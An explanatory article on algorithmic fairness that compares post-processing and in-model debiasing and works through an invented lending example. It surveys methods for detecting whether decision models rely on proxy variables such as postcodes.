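# Post-processing and in-model debiasing: what each does to group disparities and to reliance on proxy variables

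## Two places to correct a model, with a lending example

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to make or inform decisions about people. A model uses facts about a person, such as income, work history and address, to compute a score, written R. The organisation then turns the score into a decision, most often by approving everyone above some threshold. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when such decisions treat groups unequally and what developers can do about it. Its central concept is the protected attribute, written A, which is a group characteristic, such as race or sex, that decisions should not be based on.

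A model can treat groups unequally without receiving the protected attribute, A. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a hypothetical bank whose model learns from twenty years of loans. The training data include postcodes but nothing about skin colour. Many borrowers in one postcode defaulted, so the model predicts a higher risk of default for everyone who lives there. If that postcode correlates with racial origin, the bank refuses people of one origin more often. The postcode is then a proxy variable (P), a permitted input that carries information about the protected attribute. Proxy reliance is the extent to which changing the proxy, with the legitimate inputs held fixed, changes the prediction or decision.

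The bank has two faults to correct. It refuses one group more often than another, and its decisions depend on the applicant's postcode. Although the postcode produces the gap in this example, a correction can close the gap without changing the postcode's influence, or weaken that influence and still leave some of the gap. The result depends largely on whether the developer adjusts the model's output or the model itself.

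### Before, during and after training

Post-processing changes a model's scores or decisions after training, without changing the model itself. The best-known version, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), takes the existing system's scores and applies a different threshold to each group. This doesn't require access to the model's internals or knowledge of which inputs it uses.

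In-model debiasing changes how a developer trains the model, what the model takes in, or what it computes inside. Much of the literature uses the narrower term "in-processing" for changes to training. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods, gives the two standard recipes. Ordinary training looks for the model $h$ with the smallest loss $\mathcal{L}(h;D)$, a number that grows with the model's errors on the data $D$. A developer can add a constraint,

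$$\min_h \mathcal{L}(h;D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta_{\text{fair}}(h)\le\tau,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{fair}}$ measures unfairness and $\tau$ is the amount the developer will tolerate. Or the developer can add a penalty and minimise $\mathcal{L}(h;D)+\lambda\,\Omega_{\text{fair}}(h)$, where $\Omega_{\text{fair}}$ again measures unfairness and a larger $\lambda$ buys more fairness at the expense of fit. When the thing measured is a difference in outcomes between groups, either device is a gap penalty. Other in-model methods leave the training objective alone and remove an input, or erase group information from a neural network's internal layers.

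Pre-processing is a third option, which changes the training data before any model exists. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes four versions. Suppression deletes A and the inputs that correlate most with it. Massaging changes the labels of selected training examples. Reweighing gives each example a weight, and sampling gets a similar effect by duplicating some examples and dropping others.

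The stages overlap. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, a teaching text, notes that resampling falls between pre-processing and constrained training, and that choosing a decision threshold can count as either model tuning or post-processing. Kamiran and Calders classify suppression as pre-processing, but it also changes which inputs the model uses, so for the question of proxy reliance it belongs with in-model debiasing.

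One pair of words needs care. *Reweighting predictions* means rescaling a finished model's outputs, for instance multiplying every score in one group by 1.2. That is post-processing. *Reweighing*, without the t, is the Kamiran and Calders method, which acts on training examples. (Authors do not reliably keep the spellings apart: *Where to Intervene?* lists "reweighting" among the pre-processing methods.) Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, give the weight for an example with label $y$ from group $a$ as

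$$w(y,a)=\frac{\Pr(Y=y)\,\Pr(A=a)}{\Pr(Y=y,\,A=a)}.$$

Each example's weight is the share of examples with its label and group that one would expect if label and group were unrelated, divided by their actual share. If half of all past applicants got a loan and half belong to group 1, successful applicants from group 1 would be expected to make up 25% of the data. If they make up only 12.5%, each of them counts double in training, while successful applicants from group 0, at 37.5% of the data, count for two thirds each. Training on the weighted data produces a different model, which may rely on the postcode more or less than the old one did, whereas rescaling the old model's outputs leaves its coefficients unchanged.

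In practice, the choice often depends on access to the model. A vendor may retrain on its own schedule, or a programming interface may return predictions without showing how the model was built. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, gives this as the reason to prefer post-processing in such settings. The overview *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also recommends post-processing for proprietary and legacy systems, but credits in-processing with the best trade-off between fairness and usefulness, because training optimises both together. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found more studies of post-processing (45 of 95) than of pre-processing (33) or in-processing (30), with some studies counted in more than one category. However, post-processing has only the original predictions to work with,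 a limit that *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) lists first among its drawbacks.

### Three definitions of equal treatment between groups

The formulas above leave "unfairness" to be defined, and three definitions are used most often. Here $\hat{Y}=1$ means a favourable decision and $Y=1$ means a favourable label. The label is whatever the training data record as the right answer, such as whether the loan was repaid or the candidate got the job.

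Demographic parity asks for equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1).$$

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. And if the groups really differ in how often $Y=1$, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every label correctly.

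They propose looking at error rates. A model's true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable label who receive the favourable decision, and its false positive rate is the share of people with the unfavourable label who receive it anyway. Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0,\,Y=1)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1,\,Y=1).$$

Among people who would repay, in other words, each group has the same chance of a loan. Equalized odds asks for equal false positive rates as well:

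$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0,\,Y=y)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1,\,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

Put differently, once the label is known, the decision carries no further information about the group.

A model that predicts every label correctly always satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues consider this the great advantage of these criteria, but it is an advantage only to the extent that the labels can be trusted. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau whose data mark a match as successful if the company hired the applicant, although companies had systematically favoured white men for senior posts. A model that reproduced those hiring decisions exactly would satisfy equalized odds and repeat the same favouritism.

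None of the three formulas includes the inputs. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of label, group and decision. A group gap of any size therefore cannot show whether a model relies on proxy variables.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The obvious remedy is to withhold the protected attribute, A, from the model when it decides, which makes the model group-blind. In American consumer lending, the law forbids using race as an input (*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, 2021). *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes withholding A as the usual way to avoid direct discrimination, but insufficient because postcodes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information.

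The obstacle is that other inputs, alone or together, already contain A, which researchers call redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early statement of the point, uses Facebook profiles as an example. Deleting the fields for sex and "interested in" would almost surely not hide a user's homosexuality, because it can be inferred from his friends' profiles. The paper also treats redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour, as a familiar case that long predates machine learning.

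A person's address can help predict their race. Organisations that want to enforce or check fairness by race, but hold no data on it, commonly estimate it from surname and location using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. A model given the same data can make the same inference.

Redundant encoding doesn't require one strong proxy either. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One such signal is almost useless for predicting a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many of them, and together they predict it quite accurately. If a model used the attribute and the developer deletes it, retraining tends to reconstruct it from the remaining columns and produce essentially the same function. Reviewing inputs one at a time can miss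 this. Sharma distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features linked to the group, from complex proxies, which are sets of features linked to the group only in combination.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the strength of this encoding for eight pairs of dataset and protected attribute. They trained a model to predict the attribute from all the other inputs and recorded its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult (a standard set of census records), 0.98 for ethnicity in a dataset on violent crime, and above 0.99 for sex in a collection of chest X-rays. It was only 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, and 0.68 for race in employment data from Folktables.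 The strength of redundant encoding therefore varies between datasets, and a developer can measure it before training the main model.

Experiments with deletion support this. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) removed gender from the Adult data and retrained several types of model, which left both accuracy and the disparity between men and women almost unchanged. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tried deletion in four policy settings. It reduced disparities somewhat in education crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, without eliminating them, and had no effect in housing safety. In a project on the mental health of jail inmates, removing race made the models somewhat less fair on average, which can happen because information about group membership sometimes helps a model predict better for that group. According to *Algorithmic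 Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022), Amazon said it had used no data on race when it chose areas for free same-day delivery, yet in many American cities the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share among white residents.

The algebra of the simplest models shows where the group's influence goes. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, invents a society in which monthly salary is 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. An analyst who leaves ethnicity out and fits salary to education alone gets 602 plus 128 per year. Immigrants in the data have less schooling on average, so the regression loads part of the ethnic penalty onto education, and people with little schooling (mostly immigrants) now get too low a recommendation. In general, if an input $x$ has true coefficient $b_1$ and the omitted attribute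 $s$ has true coefficient $\beta$, the fitted coefficient on $x$ is

$$\hat{b}_1=b_1+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

More data will not remove the extra term. It is zero only if the attribute had no effect on the outcome, or if $x$ and $s$ are uncorrelated.

### The lending example

In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants in group 0 (A=0) and 1,000 in group 1 (A=1). Half of each group has a steady income (M=1), which is the legitimate input. In group 0, 20% of applicants live in the disfavoured postcode (P=1), compared with 80% in group 1. Income and postcode are independent within each group.

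The label Y is the decision that human loan officers made on each application in the past, and those officers were prejudiced. They approved with probability

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid M,A)=0.6+0.3M-0.5A.$$

An applicant from group 0 had a 90% chance with a steady income and a 60% chance without one. The chances for group 1 were 40% and 10%. The formula did not use postcode, so two applicants from the same group with the same income had the same chance wherever they lived.

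Now the lender trains a model on these records and, wishing to be fair, deletes A. The model sees only M and P. The best score it can compute is the expected label given those inputs, which *Classification* likens to a lookup table: for each combination of inputs, the share of past applicants who succeeded. To find it, replace the unknown A in the officers' formula by the probability that the applicant belongs to group 1. Income is no help in guessing the group, because half of each group has a steady income. The postcode is a great help. Of the 1,000 people with P=1, 800 belong to group 1, so $\Pr(A=1\mid P=1)=0.8$, and in the same way $\Pr(A=1\mid P=0)=0.2$. The officers' penalty of 0.5 therefore becomes an average deduction of 0.4 in the disfavoured postcode and 0.1 in the other:

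$$R=0.6+0.3M-0.5\,\Pr(A=1\mid P)=0.5+0.3M-0.3P.$$

Žliobaitė's formula gives the same answer. The true coefficient on the postcode P is zero, and the coefficient on the omitted attribute A is −0.5. The covariance of P and A is 0.15 and the variance of P is 0.25, so the fitted coefficient on P is −0.5 × 0.15/0.25 = −0.3.

The lender approves everyone with a score above 0.6.

| Steady income (M) | Postcode (P) | Applicants, group 0 | Applicants, group 1 | Past approvals, group 0 | Past approvals, group 1 | Score (R) | Decision |
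|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 400 | 100 | 360 | 40 | 0.8 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 400 | 90 | 160 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 100 | 240 | 10 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 400 | 60 | 40 | 0.2 | refuse |

The model approves only applicants with a steady income and the favoured postcode, who number 400 in group 0 and 100 in group 1. The approval rates are 40% and 10%, so demographic parity fails by 30 percentage points. The officers had approved 750 people in group 0, and the model approves 360 of them, a true positive rate of 48%. In group 1 it approves 40 of the 250 people the officers had approved, or 16%, so equal opportunity fails too. The false positive rates also differ, at 16% in group 0 (40 of 250) and 8% in group 1 (60 of 750), which is a second violation of equalized odds. The model agrees with the officers in 1,300 of the 2,000 cases, or 65%.

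The model never received A, and the postcode has no effect on Y once M and A are known. The coefficient of −0.3 comes from the officers' prejudice against group 1. Its size is that prejudice, 0.5, multiplied by the difference between 0.8 and 0.2, which measures how accurately a postcode indicates the group. If both groups had been spread evenly over the two postcodes, the coefficient would have been zero, however prejudiced the officers were.

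Ceccon and colleagues found the same interaction in real data. They flipped some or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable and tested the resulting models on unaltered records. In Adult, where the other inputs nearly identify a person's sex, flipping all of these labels widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.08 to 0.55. In Folktables, where the inputs encode race only weakly, the gap between racial groups grew from 0.05 to 0.09. As they removed the strongest proxies one by one, the biased labels did less damage. The invented lender falls between these cases. Its inputs predict the group with an AUC of 0.80, and its officers in effect flipped two of every three favourable labels in group 1, approving 250 people where the rule they applied to group 0 would have approved 750.

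The model's use of postcode also harms applicants the officers were not biased against. The officers approved 90 of the 100 applicants from group 0 who have a steady income and live in the disfavoured postcode, but the model refuses all 100. For any applicant with a steady income, from either group, changing the postcode from the favoured one to the disfavoured one lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5, which turns an approval into a refusal.

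## Testing whether a model relies on a proxy

In the lending example, the postcode's influence is visible in the formula for the score. An auditor of a real system often has much less information, perhaps only a file listing each past applicant's group (A), label (Y) and score (R). From that file alone, the auditor can compute every group gap defined above but cannot determine whether the model relies on a proxy, however many applicants the file lists.

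### Two scores with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues prove this with two invented scenarios. In the first, a lender's model uses two inputs. The first input, $X_1$, reveals the applicant's group, A, but carries no further information about repayment. Examples are the languages spoken at home and a great-great-grandfather's profession. Hardt and colleagues set $X_1$ equal to A. The second input, $X_2$, such as a financial record, differs between the groups only because repayment does. One group repays more often, so the most accurate score uses both inputs, $R=A+X_2$. This score profiles applicants, because two people with the same financial record get different scores if they belong to different groups.

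In the second scenario, the model uses a single input, $X_3$, such as wealth. One group is wealthier on average, but the chance of repayment depends only on wealth. The most accurate score is $R=X_3$, which uses neither group membership nor a proxy for it.

Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that the two scores, though they look very different, have the same joint distribution with Y and A. For this example only, A and Y take the values −1 and 1, and half of the applicants belong to each group. In the profiling scenario, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay (Y = 1). The financial record $X_2$ equals Y plus standard normal noise. So in group 1, 88% of the scores $A+X_2$ scatter around 1 + 1 = 2 and the other 12% around 1 − 1 = 0. In group −1, 12% scatter around 0 and 88% around −2. In the second scenario, each group's wealth has the same distribution as that group's $A+X_2$ scores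 in the profiling scenario.

That leaves the labels. In the profiling scenario, membership of group $a$ gives odds of repayment of $e^{2a}$, and a financial record of $x_2$ multiplies those odds by $e^{2x_2}$. The chance of repayment is therefore

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid A=a,\,X_2=x_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(a+x_2)}},$$

which depends only on the sum $a+x_2$, the score. In the wealth scenario the chance of repayment is $1/(1+e^{-2x_3})$, by construction. A given score thus means the same chance of repayment in both scenarios and in both groups, and nothing in the auditor's file differs.

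So demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and any other measure computed from Y, A and R must be the same for both lenders. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is also numerically the same in both scenarios, but in the first it is $X_2$, which drops the profiling, and in the second it is $X_3-A$, which lowers people's scores for belonging to group 1. Even data on all three inputs would not help much to tell the scenarios apart, because they would show only that $X_3=X_1+X_2$, which is consistent with both. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither meeting nor violating their criteria proves whether a model is fair.

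*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the two scenarios as a theorem. It represents the situation as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. The auditor can mark a variable as "resolving" if they accept the way the protected attribute, A, influences it. The paper's example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a lower share of women than of men because women had applied to more competitive departments. An auditor who accepts that explanation marks the choice of department as resolving. A score shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from A to the score without passing through a resolving variable.

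By Theorem 1, no criterion computed from the joint distribution of A, Y and the inputs can, in general, determine whether the most accurate score shows unresolved discrimination. The same holds for the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds. The two scenarios above prove this. If wealth counts as a resolving variable, the score shows unresolved discrimination in the profiling scenario but not in the wealth scenario.

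The qualifier "in general" is needed because statisticians often assume that every independence in the data comes from the arrows of the graph, not from numerical coincidence. Under that assumption, the data do narrow down the graph, and this particular pair could not arise, since it depends on $X_3$ and A cancelling exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues answer that people who design predictors routinely produce such cancellations. A more practical way to tell the pair apart is to test the model on invented applicants as well as past cases. An auditor who can submit such applicants to the profiling lender's model will see the score change when $X_1$ changes and $X_2$ stays fixed.

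### Whether an input reveals the group

The cheapest test ignores the model and examines its inputs one at a time. Sharma divides an input's values into regions, such as ten equal bands of income or the separate categories of an occupation field, and finds the region with the highest share of group members. The input counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold $T$:

$$\max_{S}\ \Pr(A=1\mid P\in S)\ \ge\ T,$$

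where $S$ runs over the regions. The reason for taking the highest share, and not some average over the whole input, is that a flexible model can single out one revealing value and treat the people who have it differently. Averages can miss such a value completely. In one of Sharma's simulations, group members were concentrated in a narrow band of a continuous input. At the strongest setting, the highest share was 0.91, but the input's correlation with the group was 0.02 and its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

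The same weakness appears in real data. In the Adult census records, mutual information (a standard average measure of association) ranks "born in the United States" as a better indicator of Asian-Pacific Islander race than "born in China", "born in India" or "born in Vietnam". Sharma's test flags the three Asian birthplaces.

The threshold takes more thought. A natural rule would be to flag any region where 95% of people belong to the group, but how hard that is to reach depends on the size of the group. Let $\pi$ be the group's share of the whole population. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in region $S$ belongs to the group are

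$$\frac{\Pr(A=1\mid P\in S)}{\Pr(A=0\mid P\in S)}=B\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},\qquad B=\frac{\Pr(P\in S\mid A=1)}{\Pr(P\in S\mid A=0)}.$$

The factor $B$ is the strength of the evidence, or how many times more common the region is among members than among non-members. A 95% share means odds of 19 to 1. If the group makes up 80% of the population, its starting odds are 4, so $B$ must be at least 4.75 to reach that share. For a group that makes up half of the population, the starting odds are 1 and $B$ must be at least 19. For a group that makes up 3%, the starting odds are about 0.031 and $B$ must be at least about 614. A fixed cut-off therefore protects the smallest groups least, because they need the strongest evidence to reach it.

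Sharma instead fixes $B$ and solves for the threshold:

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

| Group's share of the population (π) | Evidence that a fixed 95% cut-off demands | Threshold T if B = 19 for every group |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

The formula treats groups evenly but does not specify how large $B$ should be. Sharma uses 19 as an illustration in some experiments and 3 in another, and suggests that organisations calibrate it on inputs that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores. The choice can change the test's result. In the lending example, 80% of the people in the disfavoured postcode belong to group 1, which makes up half of all applicants, so the postcode supplies evidence of 4. The test flags the postcode at $B=3$, where the threshold is 75%, but not at $B=19$, where the threshold is 95%, even though the postcode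 decides the outcome for every applicant with a steady income.

The test needs only the inputs and each person's group, not labels or access to the model. Lenders usually have to estimate the group, which makes the result less accurate. If an estimator assigns a 0.9 probability of membership to every true member and 0.1 to everyone else, a region where 95% of people are members appears to be 86% members. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, which works as long as the estimator's errors are unrelated to the input being tested. That assumption fails for postcodes, the most familiar proxy, when the lender has estimated race from addresses.

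Small regions cause trouble too, since a region with a single person in it always has a share of 0% or 100%. Sharma recommends comparing the lower end of a confidence interval with the threshold. And because the test takes inputs one at a time, it misses the complex proxies described earlier. (Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods. These include a way to adjust flagged inputs so that lenders need not delete them.)

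### Whether the input changes the decision

An input can reveal the group without affecting any decision, and even an input that barely reveals it can still decide who gets a loan. To find out what a model does with a proxy, one has to change the proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues define the absence of proxy discrimination by such an intervention: for every pair of values $p$ and $p'$,

$$\Pr(R\mid do(P=p))=\Pr(R\mid do(P=p')).$$

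The notation $do(P=p)$ means setting the proxy to $p$ for everyone, whatever it was before, and letting anything that depends on it change accordingly. In the lending example, moving every applicant to the favoured postcode would raise the approval rate to 50%, and moving everyone to the disfavoured one would reduce it to zero.

Setting a proxy to a chosen value is different from comparing people who already have different values. Residents of two postcodes may also differ in income, age and much else, so comparing their scores mixes the effect of the postcode with the effects of those other differences. Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on the proxy rather than the protected attribute because the name or address on an application is easy to change. Nobody can run a trial that assigns people a race, and it is hard even to say what such a change would mean for one person.

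Their definition still asks for more than the model. If moving someone to another postcode would also change their commuting costs or job prospects, and the model uses those, the effects count. Estimating them requires a causal graph, and past data alone cannot in general supply one. Kilbertus and colleagues also give a narrower version, in which the other inputs stay fixed at $X=x$:

$$\Pr(R\mid do(P=p),\,X=x)=\Pr(R\mid do(P=p'),\,X=x).$$

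If $X$ contains the legitimate inputs, the model relies on a proxy when this equation fails to hold. An auditor who can query the model can test this directly by submitting two applications that differ only in postcode.

The broad and narrow versions can contradict each other. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), a survey of competing definitions, shows this with two small models. The first outputs $P+X_1$, in a world where P always causes $X_1$ to equal $-P$. Changing P alone changes the output, but if $X_1$ changes in response, the two cancel and the output is always zero. The second model outputs $X_1$ and ignores P, in a world where P causes $X_1$ to equal P. Changing P alone does nothing, yet the output always equals P when $X_1$ changes in response. A lender that deletes the postcode but keeps the distance to the applicant's nearest branch comes close to the second case.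 Resubmitting applications with a new postcode would reveal nothing, because the model no longer uses the postcode, so the auditor would have to think to change the distance as well.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model for such stand-ins. Their running example is the American retailer Target, which used customers' shopping histories to predict who was pregnant and then marketed baby products to them. In their definition, a program has proxy use of a protected attribute if some intermediate result $U$ in its computation meets two conditions. It must be strongly associated with the attribute, and it must influence the final output. They measure the association as

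$$d(U,A)=1-\frac{H(U\mid A)+H(A\mid U)}{H(U,A)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable. The measure is 0 if $U$ and A are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The influence of $U$ is the probability that a person's decision changes when the program replaces their value of $U$ with that of someone drawn at random. The auditor sets a minimum for each.

In the lending example, the postcode's association with the group is 0.16. Its influence is 0.25, because the postcode matters only for the half of applicants who have a steady income, and a random draw gives half of those the other postcode. An auditor who set the minimums for association and influence at 0.1 would report proxy use, but one who required an association of 0.2 would not.

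Two of the retailer cases show why Datta and colleagues require both conditions and inspect the program's internals. In the first, the retailer chooses whom to send an advertisement by checking for two products, one that pregnant customers tend to buy and one that they tend not to buy. The shopping history could reveal pregnancy, but there is no proxy use because the program does not use it that way. In the second, the retailer infers pregnancy from purchases and sends baby advertisements to those customers, but also to customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at advertisements. These extra mailings hide the association between pregnancy and receiving an advertisement. An audit of the outputs would find no gap, even though the program still infers pregnancy and uses it to target advertisements.

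Unlike Sharma's test, the method can also find proxies that several inputs form together. In a linear model, for example, it checks sums of terms as well as single terms. But the auditor needs the program's code, data that include the protected attribute, and an operator who is not trying to evade detection. A person must then judge whether each use of a proxy is acceptable. A lender's use of income might be acceptable even where income indicates a protected attribute.

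The definition requires the association to run in both directions, which can surprise a user. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a person's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex does not reveal the number. Tschantz explains that the locker number is therefore not a proxy under this definition, though the locker room is. For the same reason, a postcode field with thousands of values will score low until the program sorts the postcodes into a few classes.

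Two programs with identical outputs can differ in whether they count as using a proxy. Datta and colleagues list four properties that a definition of proxy use should have. For example, using a perfect predictor of the attribute should count the same as using the attribute itself, and a model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute should never count as using a proxy. They prove that no definition based only on which outputs go with which inputs can have all four properties, because one part of a calculation can cancel another. They therefore define proxy use by how the program is written, so rewriting the calculation may change the result.

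### Comparing coefficients with and without the group

Outside auditors often cannot read the code or submit thousands of invented applications. What they may have is a table of prices or decisions, and a common approach is to run two regressions on it:

$$R=\mu+\phi P+\gamma M+\text{error},$$
$$R=\mu'+\phi' P+\kappa A+\gamma' M+\text{error}.$$

The first leaves out the protected attribute and the second includes it. If the proxy's coefficient shrinks from $\phi$ to $\phi'$, it was carrying some of the group's influence in the first regression. This is Žliobaitė's omitted-variable formula put to work as a test, and the shift is always

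$$\phi-\phi'=\kappa\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the coefficient on P in a regression that predicts A from P and M.

The test's result depends on which outcome is on the left-hand side of the regression. If the auditor of the invented lender uses the loan officers' past decisions, the postcode's coefficient is −0.3 without A and zero with it, so the test correctly shows that the postcode matters only as a stand-in for the group. If the auditor instead uses the model's own scores, which equal $0.5+0.3M-0.3P$ exactly, adding A explains nothing further. $\kappa$ is zero and the postcode's coefficient stays at −0.3, so the test finds no shift even though the model relies on the postcode completely. When applied to a model's outputs, the test detects only the group differences that the other inputs in the regression don't explain.

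Huang and Hooker (2026) ran this test on the outputs of car insurers' pricing systems in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. The news organisation ProPublica had collected quotes from 34 insurers across 923 Illinois zip codes, all for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The suspected proxy was the logarithm of "state risk", the average cost of claims per insured vehicle in the area. The protected attribute was whether at least half of the zip code's residents were non-white, which was true of 104 zip codes.

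Huang and Hooker's main contribution is statistical. An auditor needs the standard error of a shift to judge whether it is more than noise. The usual formula adds the variances of the two regressions as if they were independent. But both regressions fit the same prices, so their errors are positively correlated and mostly cancel in the difference. Huang and Hooker subtract the covariance that the usual formula leaves out, which makes the standard error 92% smaller on average.

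The shift is statistically significant at all 34 insurers under the corrected formula, but at none under the standard one. At Farmers Automobile, for example, the coefficient on risk shifted by 22.2% when Huang and Hooker added the racial make-up of the zip code. The test statistic, which must exceed 1.645 to be significant, was 1.07 under the standard formula and 12.59 under the corrected one. Since even a trivial shift can be statistically significant, they also required the coefficient to change by more than 10%. Sixteen insurers exceeded this threshold, which Huang and Hooker describe as their own judgement.

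The data support only a modest conclusion about these companies. They describe zip codes, not people, and the racial measure comes from the census. The quotes are for a single customer profile and are not premiums that anyone paid. The risk figures date from 2012 to 2014, but the premiums date from 2017. The risk figures are also averages over all insurers, so they do not reflect any one company's losses. Huang and Hooker tested only one suspected proxy because the public data contained no other rating variable.

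The algebra above gives another reason for caution. In a companion regression that controlled for risk and for being in Chicago, all 34 insurers charged more in majority non-white zip codes, by $34 to $158 a year. This unexplained gap is $\kappa$ in the algebra above. When such a gap exists and risk is correlated with race, the coefficient on risk must differ between regressions with and without race. The companion regression explained 44% of the variation in prices on average, so the gap may come partly from territory ratings or other factors missing from the data, some of which regulators may have approved. The audit shows that prices differ by race in ways that a regression without race would partly attribute to risk. Testing whether any insurer's price would change if only the risk figure changed requires intervening on the model.

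### Measuring the distance from a proxy-free price

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, also work from the idea that a proxy does harm by letting the model guess the group, but they express the result as a single number between 0 and 1. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the expected outcome for someone with inputs $x$ in group $a$. An accurate group-blind model averages over the groups, as the invented lender's model did:

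$$\mu(x)=\sum_a \mu(x,a)\,\Pr(A=a\mid x).$$

The last factor is the guess. To remove it, one can replace the probabilities with weights $v_a$ that are the same for everyone. Lindholm and colleagues treat every price of the form $c+\sum_a v_a\,\mu(x,a)$ as free of proxy discrimination, where $c$ is a constant and the weights are not negative and add up to at most 1. Their measure is the squared distance from the actual price to the nearest price of that kind, as a share of the variance of the actual price:

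$$\mathrm{PD}(R)=\frac{\min_{c,v}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(R-c-\sum_a v_a\,\mu(X,a))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

The loan officers' rule in the lending example was $\mu(x,a)=0.6+0.3M-0.5a$. Any weighted average of the rule's versions for the two groups varies with income but not with postcode. The average closest to the model's score is $0.35+0.3M$, and the two differ by the postcode term. That term accounts for half of the variance of the model's scores, so PD is 0.5. Lindholm and colleagues measure "demographic unfairness" as the share of the variance that lies between the groups' average scores, which is 0.18 here. This is much smaller than PD because one in five members of each group lives in the postcode typical of the other.

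An auditor can also divide the measure among the inputs to see how much each contributes. In the lending example, the postcode accounts for all of it. In a real insurance dataset with ethnicity as the protected attribute, Lindholm and colleagues found substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group and identified the main variables behind it.

To use the measure, an auditor needs outcomes and group membership for a sample large enough to estimate $\mu(x,a)$, which then becomes the standard of comparison. Any input that affects the outcome within each group belongs in $\mu(x,a)$, so a price may depend on it freely. This is reasonable for insurance claims, because some roads are more dangerous than others, but much less reasonable when the labels record human decisions. Suppose the loan officers had never looked at race but had marked down applicants from the disfavoured postcode,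 approving with probability $0.5+0.3M-0.3P$. The model would learn the same score it has now and refuse the same people, but PD would be zero, so the measure would fail to detect redlining.

The measure has a second gap because it lets the weights add up to less than 1. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate it with a risk factor $X$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an expected claim of $0.5+X+A$. If members of the costlier group are more common at high values of $X$, with $\Pr(A=1\mid X)=X$, the group-blind price is $0.5+2X$ and PD is 0.25. If they are more common at low values, inferring the group from $X$ flattens the price instead of steepening it. A flatter price is still permitted, so PD is zero even though the insurer's model still infers the group.

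### Why the definitions disagree

The tests give different answers partly because their designers mean different things by proxy discrimination. Tschantz sorts the definitions by the relationships they require between the proxy, the protected attribute and the decision. Some writers require only that the proxy be associated with the attribute. Tschantz finds this too weak to be useful alone, since almost any variable has some correlation with race. The correlation also depends on the population. It could be absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta, and an auditor of a hiring tool sold everywhere would have to decide which population to use.

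Most definitions add that the model must use the proxy, but they differ on how the proxy must be linked to the attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues require the attribute to be a cause of the proxy. Tschantz objects with the example of an employer that tries to avoid workers with high healthcare costs by asking applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness to gather carts is a reasonable proxy for low healthcare costs, but neither causes the other, because both result from good health.

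Some definitions also depend on the overall result. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against workplace discrimination, has a policy of bringing a disparate-impact case only if the employer's final decisions also differ between groups. A rule like that would not catch the retailer that hid its pregnancy predictions with extra mailings.

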